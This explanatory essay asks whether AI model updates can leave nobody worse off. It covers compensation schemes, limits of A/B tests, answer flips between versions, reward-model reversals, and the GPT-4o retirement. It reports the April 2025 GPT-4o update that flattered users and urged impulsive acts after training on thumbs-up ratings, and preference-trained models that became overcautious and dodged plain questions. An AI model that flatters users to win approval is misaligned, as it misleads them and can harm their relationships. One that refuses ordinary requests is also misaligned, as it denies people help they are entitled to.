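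The programme also shows why losers might not trust promised compensation. Stiglitz's dairy farmers feared that a later government would cut their payments. This programme began to shut down in July 2022 under a clause in its own legislation, though the tariff cuts made in return for it did not end. People already receiving help could keep getting it, but the Department of Labor cannot accept or decide new petitions. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*, a fact sheet from December 2024, reported 995 undecided petitions covering 150,058 workers.

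The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending the programme to people who lose their jobs to technology or to major changes in government policy. The Department of Labor would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and workers could apply individually or as a group. The list would make it easier to prove why a job was lost, but many people would still earn less than before, even with training and temporary support. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) includes commitment and speed among its principles for helping workers whom AI displaces.

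### Sharing the gains from AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) works out what it would take to prevent any group of workers from becoming worse off as AI improves. In its model, AI can replace some workers, such as translators and routine coders, while others, such as engineers, build it. As AI becomes more productive, the replaceable workers' wages fall along with the price of AI. Engineers' wages rise faster than output because both AI companies and other firms want to hire them. The wages of doctors, teachers and others who are neither replaced by AI nor employed to build it rise in line with output.

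A simple version of the model has equal numbers of engineers and replaceable workers, who matter equally in production and each earn £40,000 at first. Only engineers build AI. The table shows what happens as AI's productivity rises from the level at which firms start to use it.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker earns | Engineer earns | Tax on engineers that restores the others' £40,000 | Tax on engineers that equalises incomes |
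|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40,000 | £40,000 | none | none |
| 2.25 | £26,667 | £60,000 | 22 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 4 | £20,000 | £80,000 | 25 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 16 | £10,000 | £160,000 | 19 per cent | 47 per cent |

The tax needed to prevent losses rises and then falls, because the engineers' pay eventually grows much faster than the compensation they owe. At a productivity of 4, each engineer pays £20,000 and keeps £60,000. The tax needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. Neither tax leaves anyone worse off than before AI, so the Pareto test does not rank one above the other.

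Retraining does not narrow the wage gap in this model. As long as firms are still replacing workers with AI, the ratio of the two groups' wages depends only on the technology, not on how many people are in each group. A translator who becomes an engineer earns much more, but those who remain translators gain nothing relative to engineers.

These tax rates assume that people work just as much whatever the tax. If engineers worked less because of the tax, each rate would raise less money, and the government would need a higher rate to pay the same compensation. The model also treats all replaceable workers as identical, which leaves out the problem of finding out how much each one lost.

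Public proposals often aim at AI companies instead of engineers. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as expecting taxes "on people like me" and perhaps specifically on AI companies. They also cite OpenAI, another AI developer, which called for governments to rely more on taxes on capital, including capital gains at the top, corporate income and possibly sustained returns from AI. These statements indicate who might pay, but to tell whether anyone would remain worse off, we would also need to know who would receive the money and how much.

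Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, a tax on its profits cannot at first cover the workers' losses. Suppose 100 workers earn £40,000 a year each, and AI becomes able to do each job for slightly less. The company sells enough AI to do one worker's job, at £39,600 a year, and makes a profit of £400. Competition from AI lowers all 100 workers' pay to £39,600, so together they lose £40,000. Taxing all of the profit would replace 1 per cent of that loss. As AI improves, the company's profits eventually exceed the workers' losses, and a profit tax alone is enough. Until then, the government must also tax the workers who gain.

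*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a different objection to taxing profits. It shows that when firms automate more than is good for the economy, a proportional profit tax does not change their decisions. If automation raises a firm's profit from £8 million to £10 million, a 30 per cent tax lowers the two figures to £5.6 million and £7 million, and the firm still automates. Jackson and Kanik see an advantage in a tax that leaves decisions unchanged, because the gains from AI then remain available to share, but this is a disadvantage if some of the automation should not happen.

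A basic income would pay everyone the same amount, so the government would not have to identify the losers. In the example with a productivity of 4, the basic income would have to be £20,000 to restore the replaceable workers' income. Engineers would receive it too, so the tax on them would have to be 50 per cent instead of 25. Both groups would end up with the same incomes as under the targeted payment, as long as the higher rate did not make engineers work less. But a translator who had lost £35,000 would still be £15,000 short.

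Korinek and Stiglitz mention another proposal, to give workers shares in companies so that their incomes rise with those of other shareholders. This would leave a translator no worse off only if the dividends replaced her lost wages. They also show how shorter patents could pass more of an invention's benefits to consumers through lower prices. Lower prices would help people who have lost most of their income less than those who still have money to spend.

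### Losses that a tax cannot reach

A translator who gets her full salary for life may still miss her work. Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs can provide meaning and dignity as well as money, in which case subsidising jobs may be better than paying people a basic income. They also point out that most people live meaningful lives after they retire. If the translator would give up a £40,000 job only for at least £50,000 a year, the Pareto rule requires paying her that much. If no amount would be enough, she can veto the technology however much it benefits everyone else.

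Many losers also live outside the countries where the winners pay tax. Suppose an American company sells software that replaces call-centre workers in Manila. The company's profits and its engineers' salaries are mostly in the United States, so the Philippine government can tax little of the gain. The American government can tax it but has no obligation to send the money abroad, so it could compensate every displaced American and still leave the workers in Manila uncompensated. Korinek and Stiglitz raise the same difficulty for trade, where a change in one country's barriers shifts income between other countries and only payments across borders can undo the losses.

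## Could training or testing guarantee that an AI update harms nobody?

Compensating people harmed by a new technology is difficult, especially across borders. A company updating an AI model could instead try to release only versions that harm nobody. It would have to detect every harm before release or train the new version in a way that rules harm out.

### What a randomised test can show

Companies usually test an update by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. Suppose 70 per cent of users finish a task with the old version and 75 per cent with the new one. If enough people took part, the company can be confident that the update raises the success rate by about five percentage points. But each user had only one version, so if a user failed with the new one, nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with the old one.

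Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, asks how much we can learn from such a test about the "fraction negatively affected", the share of people for whom a change makes the outcome worse. If the only outcomes are success and failure, there are four types of user: those who succeed either way, those who fail either way, those who succeed only with the change, and those who succeed only without it. Very different mixtures of these types can produce the same test results.

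| Type of user | If the update harms as few as possible | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with either version | 70% | 45% |
| Succeeds only with the old version | 0% | 25% |
| Succeeds only with the new version | 5% | 30% |
| Succeeds with neither | 25% | 0% |

Both columns give a success rate of 70 per cent with the old version and 75 per cent with the new one. The update may have helped one user in twenty and harmed none, or it may have harmed a quarter of all users.

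To derive these limits, let μ₀ be the success rate with the old version and μ₁ the rate with the new one. Everyone whom the update harms succeeds with the old version, so their share is at most μ₀. They also fail with the new version, so it is at most 1 − μ₁. The fall in the success rate, μ₀ − μ₁, equals the share harmed minus the share helped, so the share harmed is at least μ₀ − μ₁. Together:

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

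A company that knows more about its users can narrow the range by working out the limits for each kind of user and averaging them, weighted by group size. Suppose a fifth of users write in Welsh. Their success rate falls from 30 to 15 per cent, while everyone else's rises from 80 to 90 per cent, so the overall rates are still 70 and 75 per cent. The update then harms between 15 and 30 per cent of the Welsh writers and at most 10 per cent of the others, which is between 3 and 14 per cent of all users.

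The company now knows that the update harms somebody. If it kept the old version for people who write in Welsh, the range would be 0 to 8 per cent. When each group gets the version that suits it better on average, it is always possible, but seldom certain, that nobody loses.

Kallus proves that these limits are the narrowest that the data allow, even with infinitely many users. The data can show that the fraction is zero only if, in every group of users who look alike in the data, either nobody succeeds with the old version or everybody succeeds with the new one. A company might meet this condition for a feature that the old version lacked, such as reading a certain type of file. For ordinary tasks, the condition almost never holds, because there are nearly always some users who succeed with the old version and some who fail with the new one.

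Even a perfect test result would not prove that an update harms nobody, because tests include only some users. If 3,000 people try the new version and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Among a billion users, that rate would mean about a million failures.

The method also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people have. If students use the model to write applications for a limited number of university places, a better version can hurt applicants who still have the old one or don't use the model.

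### Asking both versions the same question

If users tried both versions in turn, they would bring different tasks to each or have had practice by the second attempt. A developer can avoid this by asking both versions the same question. A case that the old model handled correctly and its replacement gets wrong is called a negative flip.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted flips in updates to freely downloadable language models. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey. The main comparison covers five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each rate in the table is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

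| Test | Lowest flip rate among the five updates | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| School mathematics | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, but flips occurred in all of them. The update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised accuracy on the general knowledge test by 14.2 percentage points, but the new version missed 217 of the 880 questions that the old one had answered correctly.

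Some of these flips are probably lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat. Accuracy on the science test was close to the 25 per cent that guessing would achieve, and if two versions guessed at random among four options, three quarters of the old one's correct answers would flip. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and were released between December 2023 and April 2025. The largest current models may have lower rates on these tests, since a model that gets nearly everything right has few flips. But results on an easy test are weak evidence about the harder tasks people use such a model for.

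Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs that would let a developer catch flips without knowing the right answers. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a question that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Flips might occur on questions that were hard for the old version, so one sign was low confidence in the old version's answer. It scored 0.74 to 0.84 on the general knowledge test, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval.

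The new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the general knowledge test when the researchers considered only questions that the old version had answered correctly. A company serving real users would not know which questions those were. On the full set of questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because low confidence also flags questions that both versions get wrong. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No sign worked best for every task or every update.

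A developer could still use a warning sign to send the riskiest questions back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending back 10 per cent of questions each time. The best sign in each case caught between 29 and 40 per cent of the flips. Sending a question back can't create a flip, because the user gets the old version's answer, but it gives up any improvement on that question. Without a perfect warning sign, a developer can be sure of avoiding every flip only by sending every question back, which cancels the update.

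Developers can also train the new version to flip less often. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues did this at Apple in *MUSCLE* (2024), with models fine-tuned for particular tasks. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but 10.3 per cent of all the questions flipped from right to wrong. That is about 14 per cent of the questions Llama 1 had answered correctly.

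The method trains the new version further. The model in training learns to match the ordinary new version wherever it predicts the next word correctly, and the old version wherever it doesn't. In the Llama update, this reduced flips from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of all questions and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. The method worked less well when the new version was already much better than the old. In an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on the same test rose from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent.

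### From a wrong answer to a worse-off person

Requiring that no answer get worse is much stricter than requiring that no person be worse off, because a user who loses some correct answers may gain more from others. Suppose each user asks 100 questions and the old version gets 80 of them right. The new version gets 5 per cent of those 80 wrong but half of the other 20 right, so on average a user loses four correct answers and gains ten. Ada can weigh the answers she lost against the ones she gained without comparing herself with Ben, so she may still prefer the update.

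An average gain of six answers does not protect everyone. If each question turns out independently of the others, about 17 users in 1,000 will lose more correct answers than they gain, by chance. Others will lose only one correct answer, but on an important question, such as what dose of a drug to take.

Tests with right and wrong answers also miss other kinds of loss, such as the change in manner that upset many users when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in 2025. A low flip rate is useful evidence that an update will not disrupt people's work. But the test questions are not linked to particular users, so the rate cannot show how many people are worse off or whether the same people lose out repeatedly.

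### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

A developer could build people's preferences into training instead of checking for losses afterwards. Many companies already ask people which of two responses they prefer and train the model to produce the preferred kind, but this training can itself cause flips.

*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after two common forms of preference training. GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses worse after training in 20 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the data and the method. Some of the trained models had become too cautious, and one avoided a direct answer when asked for the toughest questions in the world. The researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model on examples where training seemed to be making it worse. With the penalty, responses got worse less often in all eight comparisons that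 GPT-4 Turbo judged, but still in 16 to 32 per cent of cases.

One common form of preference training uses a reward model, a program that gives each response a numerical score. The developer fits it to the comparisons people have made, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. If r(x) is the score of response x, a comparison in which somebody preferred y to x adds this amount to the total error, or loss:

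log(1 + e^(r(x) − r(y)))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores two points lower. Fitting means choosing the scores that minimize the total loss.

In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that a perfectly fitted reward model can rank a response below one that every voter likes less. The "voters" may be people or written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) build on this result in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* and explain why it can happen.

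The result concerns linear reward models, which represent each response as a list of numbers and score it by a weighted sum of those numbers. Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate the problem with one voter and three responses. Suppose the numbers measure detail and accuracy relative to response b, and the voter cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the voter |
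|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The voter ranks a first, then c, then b. Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to one, which limits how large the scores can get. The next table gives the loss for two choices of weights, with the weight on detail first.

| The voter's preference | Loss with weights (1, 0) | Loss with weights (0.6, 0.8) |
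|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| a over c | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| c over b | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Total | 1.32 | 1.57 |

The weights (0.6, 0.8) rank all three responses correctly, but the weights (1, 0), which put b above c, have a lower loss. Responses b and c are so similar that ranking them correctly reduces the loss by less than 0.01. Separating a clearly from the other two reduces it far more, and that requires putting the weight on detail. The best weights are almost exactly (1, 0), so the fitted model ranks b above c, even though the only voter prefers c.

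With one voter, the reversal depends on the limit on the weights. With several voters, disagreement has a similar effect. If two voters disagree about a pair of responses, the pair adds 1.39 to the loss when its scores are equal and 3.10 when they differ by three points. Each disputed pair therefore keeps scores close together. Ge and colleagues' example produces the reversal with two voters, six responses and no explicit limit.

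### Would a better reward model help?

A useful reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it must work from their features. The problem would disappear if the model could instead give each response any score, independently of the others. When every voter compares every pair, fitting scores this way produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that never ranks a dominated option above one that dominates it.

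Hollender and Kraiczy prove that reversals can still occur when the score is a more flexible formula, a polynomial, which adds terms such as detail squared or detail times accuracy. For any limit d on the polynomial's degree, they construct a set of d(d + 1) + 2 responses for which the best-fitting polynomial ranks one pair in the opposite order from every voter. That is eight responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, and three voters are enough in each case.

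In these examples, the voters agree about only one pair of responses, and the two responses in that pair are nearly identical. The disputed pairs determine how the score rises and falls across the whole range of responses. The formula isn't flexible enough to fit them and also reverse direction in the tiny gap between the two responses in the agreed pair.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with a single hidden layer, and they conjecture that it extends to larger networks, including those behind current language models. These results show that fitting a reward model cannot guarantee that it will respect unanimity on every dataset. They don't show how often reversals occur in practice, and a larger model might remove the reversal in any particular example.

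Changing the data can restore the guarantee for linear reward models. The comparisons must cover every direction equally, so that differences in accuracy are as common as differences in detail or any mixture of the two. The differences must also all have the same length, because the guarantee can fail if the lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that under these conditions, if at least two voters have different priorities, the fitted model respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody has compared.

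In the three-response example, the difference between b and c is about a seventieth as long as the difference between a and b. Rescaling all three differences to the same length is just enough to make the model rank c above b. A developer can easily rescale lengths, but covering every direction may require collecting new comparisons. Ge and colleagues instead avoided the problem by replacing loss minimisation with a rule adapted from voting theory.

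Even a reward model that respected every unanimous preference would not guarantee a harmless update. Hollender and Kraiczy note that large groups of raters seldom all agree on which of two responses is better, which is one reason they prefer to treat a few principles as the voters. When voters disagree, respecting unanimity does not directly limit the scores, so the model can favour a response that some users like much less than the one they used to get. The guarantee also covers only how responses compare with each other, while the Pareto filter would require a comparison with what the old version gave each user.

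### Better for every group

*PAFO*, a method from Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), does make that comparison with an earlier model, but for groups instead of individuals. The paper studies personalised reward models, which use information about each user to predict which responses that user will prefer. These models predict unusual preferences less accurately because most of their training data comes from people with common ones. Giving minority users more weight in training can help them but harm the majority.

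Zhao and colleagues count a new model as a Pareto improvement if no group's average result gets worse and at least one group's gets better. They first train a model on everyone's data, which makes it a specialist in majority preferences. They then train a copy of it further on each minority group's data to produce a specialist for that group. Finally, they train a single model to imitate the relevant specialist on each example. The finished model does not need the user's group as an input.

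They tested the method on two sets of preferences. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15 per cent of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. DSP has five types of user, three of which are minorities of 5 per cent each. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which response a user would prefer.

| | Standard reward model | Personalised model | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|
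| PersonalLLM, minority | 56.67% | 70.33% | 75.00% |
| PersonalLLM, majority | 87.88% | 89.29% | 91.06% |
| DSP, minority | 31.47% | 69.67% | 74.47% |
| DSP, majority | 78.76% | 78.40% | 78.72% |

PAFO improves all four figures compared with the personalised model it builds on. Compared with the standard model, it raises the minority's accuracy on DSP by 43 percentage points but lowers the majority's by 0.04. Whether PAFO passes the test therefore depends on which model it replaces. The 0.04-point drop is small enough to be chance, and few people would reject the update because of it. But a strict filter rejects even small losses, so anyone applying it must decide in advance how large a measured drop counts as real.

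The method achieves much more than training for the minority alone. On DSP, a model specialised in minority preferences reached 82.73 per cent accuracy for those users but fell to 49.41 per cent for the majority, which is close to chance.

An update can raise every group's average and still harm some members. Suppose a group has four users, and a model predicts their preferences with accuracies of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent. An update changes these to 95, 90, 80 and 45. The group's average rises from 75 to 77.5 per cent, although the last user is much worse off. The main DSP results also combine the three minority types in one figure and the two majority types in another, so a whole type could lose without either figure falling.

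Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy became more equal between users. That is good news for people with unusual preferences, but it doesn't show that nobody was harmed, because accuracy also becomes more equal when it falls for the best-served users.

In principle, a developer could make the groups smaller until each contained one person. Accuracy for each user would then be measured on very little data. If Cleo has made 20 comparisons, one more wrong prediction lowers the accuracy measured for her by five percentage points.

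## Which changes to a widely used AI system could pass?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the default for the previous 451 days, without warning users. Some found that their work routines no longer worked, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake and promised three days later to bring GPT-4o back. It returned only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that its newer models gave users more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

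It is unclear how many people that is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* gives roughly 800,000, which implies 800 million users, a number closer to ChatGPT's weekly audience. Both figures probably understate how many people wanted the model, because most users don't subscribe and so couldn't choose it. The difference hardly matters for the Pareto filter, since one objection would have been enough to block the change.

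In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to appeal to users' rights. Some people evidently minded having the decision made for them, so even a better model might not have satisfied them.

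Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship and 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equal substitute. These figures are rough because a language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked its classifications of reasons on only 200 of them. Both studies cover only people who protested publicly.

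The removal clearly failed the preference test. It is harder to establish whether it made anyone's life worse. A psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed compared the removal to losing a relationship, but OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5. Protesters called the later models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test that claim and, as its title indicates, disputes it. Even if the later models are just as empathetic, a user may still prefer the old one.

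Releasing GPT-5 and removing GPT-4o were separate changes, and most of the protest was about the removal. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 and kept GPT-4o, far fewer users would have had a reason to object.

### Who could lose

The table lists seven possible changes and names somebody who might lose from each. The first column of losers is based on the preference test, applied to users, and the second on the wellbeing test.

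| Change | User who might object | User whose life might go worse | Non-user who might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, cheaper or faster | nobody, if the answers really are the same | somebody who already uses it too much | a translator whose clients switch to it |
| A defect fixed | a shopkeeper whose software corrects for the defect | the same shopkeeper | the shopkeeper's customers |
| A new optional feature | somebody who dislikes longer menus | somebody whom the feature tempts into a bad habit | somebody whose voice it imitates |
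| Fewer mistaken refusals | a parent who liked the caution | somebody at risk of self-harm | the victim of a request that slips through |
| Less flattery | somebody who enjoys it | somebody with no other encouragement | a friend who must now do the comforting |
| Stricter refusal of dangerous requests | a would-be poisoner | a nurse whom it refuses by mistake | the nurse's patient |
| A different political tone | supporters of the side it moves away from | somebody whom the new tone misleads | people who dislike how users then vote |

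Cheaper or faster answers come closest to passing. Among users, a cut in costs would pass even if the company kept the whole saving, since its owners would gain and nobody would pay more. But users need to know that the answers haven't changed. When ChatGPT began choosing models automatically in August 2025, some users suspected it was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker ones. Lower prices can also harm people who don't use the system, because they help fraudsters. If £100 pays for 20,000 convincing scam messages instead of 10,000, more people will receive one.

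Even fixing a defect can harm people who have adapted to it. Suppose a model always swaps the day and month when it reads American invoices, and a shopkeeper's software swaps them back. Once the developer corrects the model, the software will swap dates that are already right.

Removing a setting can cause the same kind of trouble. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings that developers used to control how varied a model's answers were. Recent models return an error if a program sets any of these to a value other than the default. A program that does so will fail when its owner switches from an older model to a recent one, even if the recent model gives better answers.

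Other people have relied on a behaviour emotionally. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that compared Reddit posts about this change with posts about the switch to GPT-5. Both changes provoked anger, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was completely gone. The company no longer wanted to offer erotic roleplay, but for some users it was the main reason for having the app.

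Users may believe they have lost something even when no change has been announced. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, users reported in about 22 per cent of discussions of models that a companion's personality had drifted within a single version. A company that asked everyone whether an update had made them worse off would therefore also receive complaints about changes it had not made.

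An optional feature avoids most of these losses if the old behaviour stays the default. A user who ignores it loses only a little screen space. But making a feature optional for users doesn't protect non-users. For example, a user can switch on a voice-imitation tool and copy the voice of someone who hasn't agreed to it.

A change in political tone fails the Pareto rule whenever two users want opposite tones, for example in how the model describes a tax. Letting each user choose a tone would satisfy both, but it could leave them with a more one-sided picture of politics. It could also affect non-users, who live under the governments that these users help elect.

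### Refusing more and refusing less

In its retirement announcement, OpenAI also promised to address "unnecessary refusals". Suppose a model receives 100,000 honest questions about medicines and 100 from people who want to poison somebody. The model can't always tell them apart, so the developer has to decide how cautious to make it.

| Version | Honest questions refused | Dangerous questions refused |
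|---|---|---|
| Current | 10,000 | 90 |
| Less cautious | 2,000 | 75 |
| More cautious | 20,000 | 97 |
| Better at telling them apart | 2,000 | 95 |

The less cautious version answers 8,000 more honest questions but helps 15 more poisoners, harming their victims. The more cautious version stops seven more poisoners but turns away 10,000 more honest users. Neither change passes, so the filter keeps whatever level of caution the developer happened to choose first.

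The last version improves both figures. If it still answers every honest question that the current version answers, and still refuses every dangerous question that the current version refuses, it disappoints only five would-be poisoners. Any one of them can still veto it under the preference test. It might pass the wellbeing test if getting caught would ruin the poisoners' lives, but a fraudster who expects to get away with a crime may well be better off with the model's help.

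A group that wants to make this change has to leave would-be misusers out of "everyone", or at least ignore their wish to do harm. Ignoring only that wish is less drastic, because a man who has asked how to poison his neighbour would still count when an update made the model worse at checking his tax return. The group could instead choose a baseline of rights, under which nobody was entitled to help with a poisoning, just as nobody was entitled to own slaves.

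Either approach relies on a moral judgement that the poisoner need not share, so the judgement can't come from unanimous agreement. It is easy to make in his case, but harder when someone asks for help evading censorship or for information about assisted dying, because one government may treat the request as misuse while another protects it as a right.

### Flattery

The two tests give different results most clearly for flattery, because there is evidence both that people like it and that it can harm them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, some people received a response that took their side in a quarrel and others received one that did not. People whose side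 the model took rated its response about 9 per cent higher and trusted the model more. They were also more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28 per cent lower when they imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and 10 per cent lower when they discussed one of their own.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled versions of a model. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

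A separate experiment assigned 1,364 people to one of these versions or to no AI for three weeks. Those with the agreeable version ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was small, but it favored the neutral version, even though people chose the agreeable one.

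Replacing the agreeable version with the neutral one would therefore fail the preference test by a wide margin. It would do better on the wellbeing test and would probably help non-users too, since the other person in the quarrel would be more likely to get an apology, though Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The change still might not pass the wellbeing test, because some users may benefit from the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10 per cent of the online discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's flattery or related behaviour, and a similar share expressed serious concern. Some users valued the behaviour as emotional support, and a lonely person who gets no encouragement elsewhere may be worse off without it.

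Adding flattery to a neutral model would also fail, because 45 per cent of the 500 participants preferred one of the other versions. Somebody has a reason to veto changing a model's manner, whatever manner it starts with.

### Keeping the old version

A company can avoid many of these losses by keeping the old version available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use it and developers can apply for access. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledges that retirement hurts users who value a particular model, but explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number.

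Suppose keeping one old model running costs £4 million a year, not counting the cost of answering questions. If 800,000 people want it, they could cover this by paying £5 each, and 100,000 people could cover it by paying £40 each. If only 1,000 want it, the cost is £4,000 each, and most of them would presumably rather switch. When users can't or won't pay, either the company's owners or its other customers must lose something to keep the model running.

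Keeping old models running also gets more expensive over time. A company that releases a model every two months and never retires any will have 30 to run after five years. If computers are scarce, the old models also take capacity from the new ones, which is why Anthropic retires models. Outsiders can't easily check how serious the problem is. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* questioned the argument by pointing out that OpenAI already offers developers around a hundred models.

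Keeping a model's name in the menu may not be enough either. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Someone who subscribed to discuss their grief with GPT-4o could therefore select it and still get answers from a different model.

Keeping the old version available defeats the purpose of some changes. If a new version refuses to help poisoners and the old one doesn't, poisoners will use the old one. The same applies to any fault that harms people other than the user.

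Making the new version opt-in protects users who never change their settings, because they keep the version they have, but many of them will miss improvements they would have liked. OpenAI has to choose some default, and it conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." More controls over tone help, but most of the people in the flattery experiment would have used them to choose the agreeable version.

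Users may also see an opt-in as the first step towards a compulsory change, much as the customers of Stiglitz's dams expected to lose their cheap electricity eventually. GPT-4o's users would have been right to fear this. When Altman restored the model, he said OpenAI would watch how many people used it in deciding when to retire it, and the company retired it six months later.

### Notice and money

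Notice gives people time to test a replacement, rewrite their software or say goodbye. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice. On 30 September 2026 it told Claude Sonnet 4.5 users that the model would retire on 30 November. Claude Opus 3 users had about six months' notice. ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

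Platformer argued that companies should wait several months before retiring a model, except where the model risks catastrophic harm. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual changes, published schedules and a short period in which both models are available. All of these measures require the company to pay to run the old model for longer, but only for a limited time.

Advance notice works best for losses that come from having to change quickly. A developer who needs three weeks to adapt a program loses little beyond those three weeks of work if she has two months' notice. But someone who prefers GPT-4o's company will be just as unhappy to lose it when the two months are over.

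The company could offer such people a refund or a credit. Suppose Ada pays £20 a month, and the old model is worth £60 a month to her and the new one £35. The switch costs her £25 a month, so refunding her entire fee would leave her £5 short. A £5 credit for each of 100 million users would cost £500 million a month and leave her £20 short, while most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. If the company instead asked users how much they had lost, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Refunds also wouldn't help people who use the free version, and non-users who lose from the change have no account the company could credit.

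Of the posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, about 1 per cent sought compensation or another remedy for losses, while 42 per cent wanted access to GPT-4o. The protesters may have thought that no payment could replace the model, or that they had no chance of getting one.

### Faults that a veto would preserve

All these measures aim to protect people from bad changes, but a veto also blocks good ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users in a small test appeared to like it, so OpenAI released it.

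The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Under a strict Pareto filter, the flattering version would have stayed, because it was already in force and replacing it would have required the consent of everyone who liked its manner, and the test had shown that some people did.

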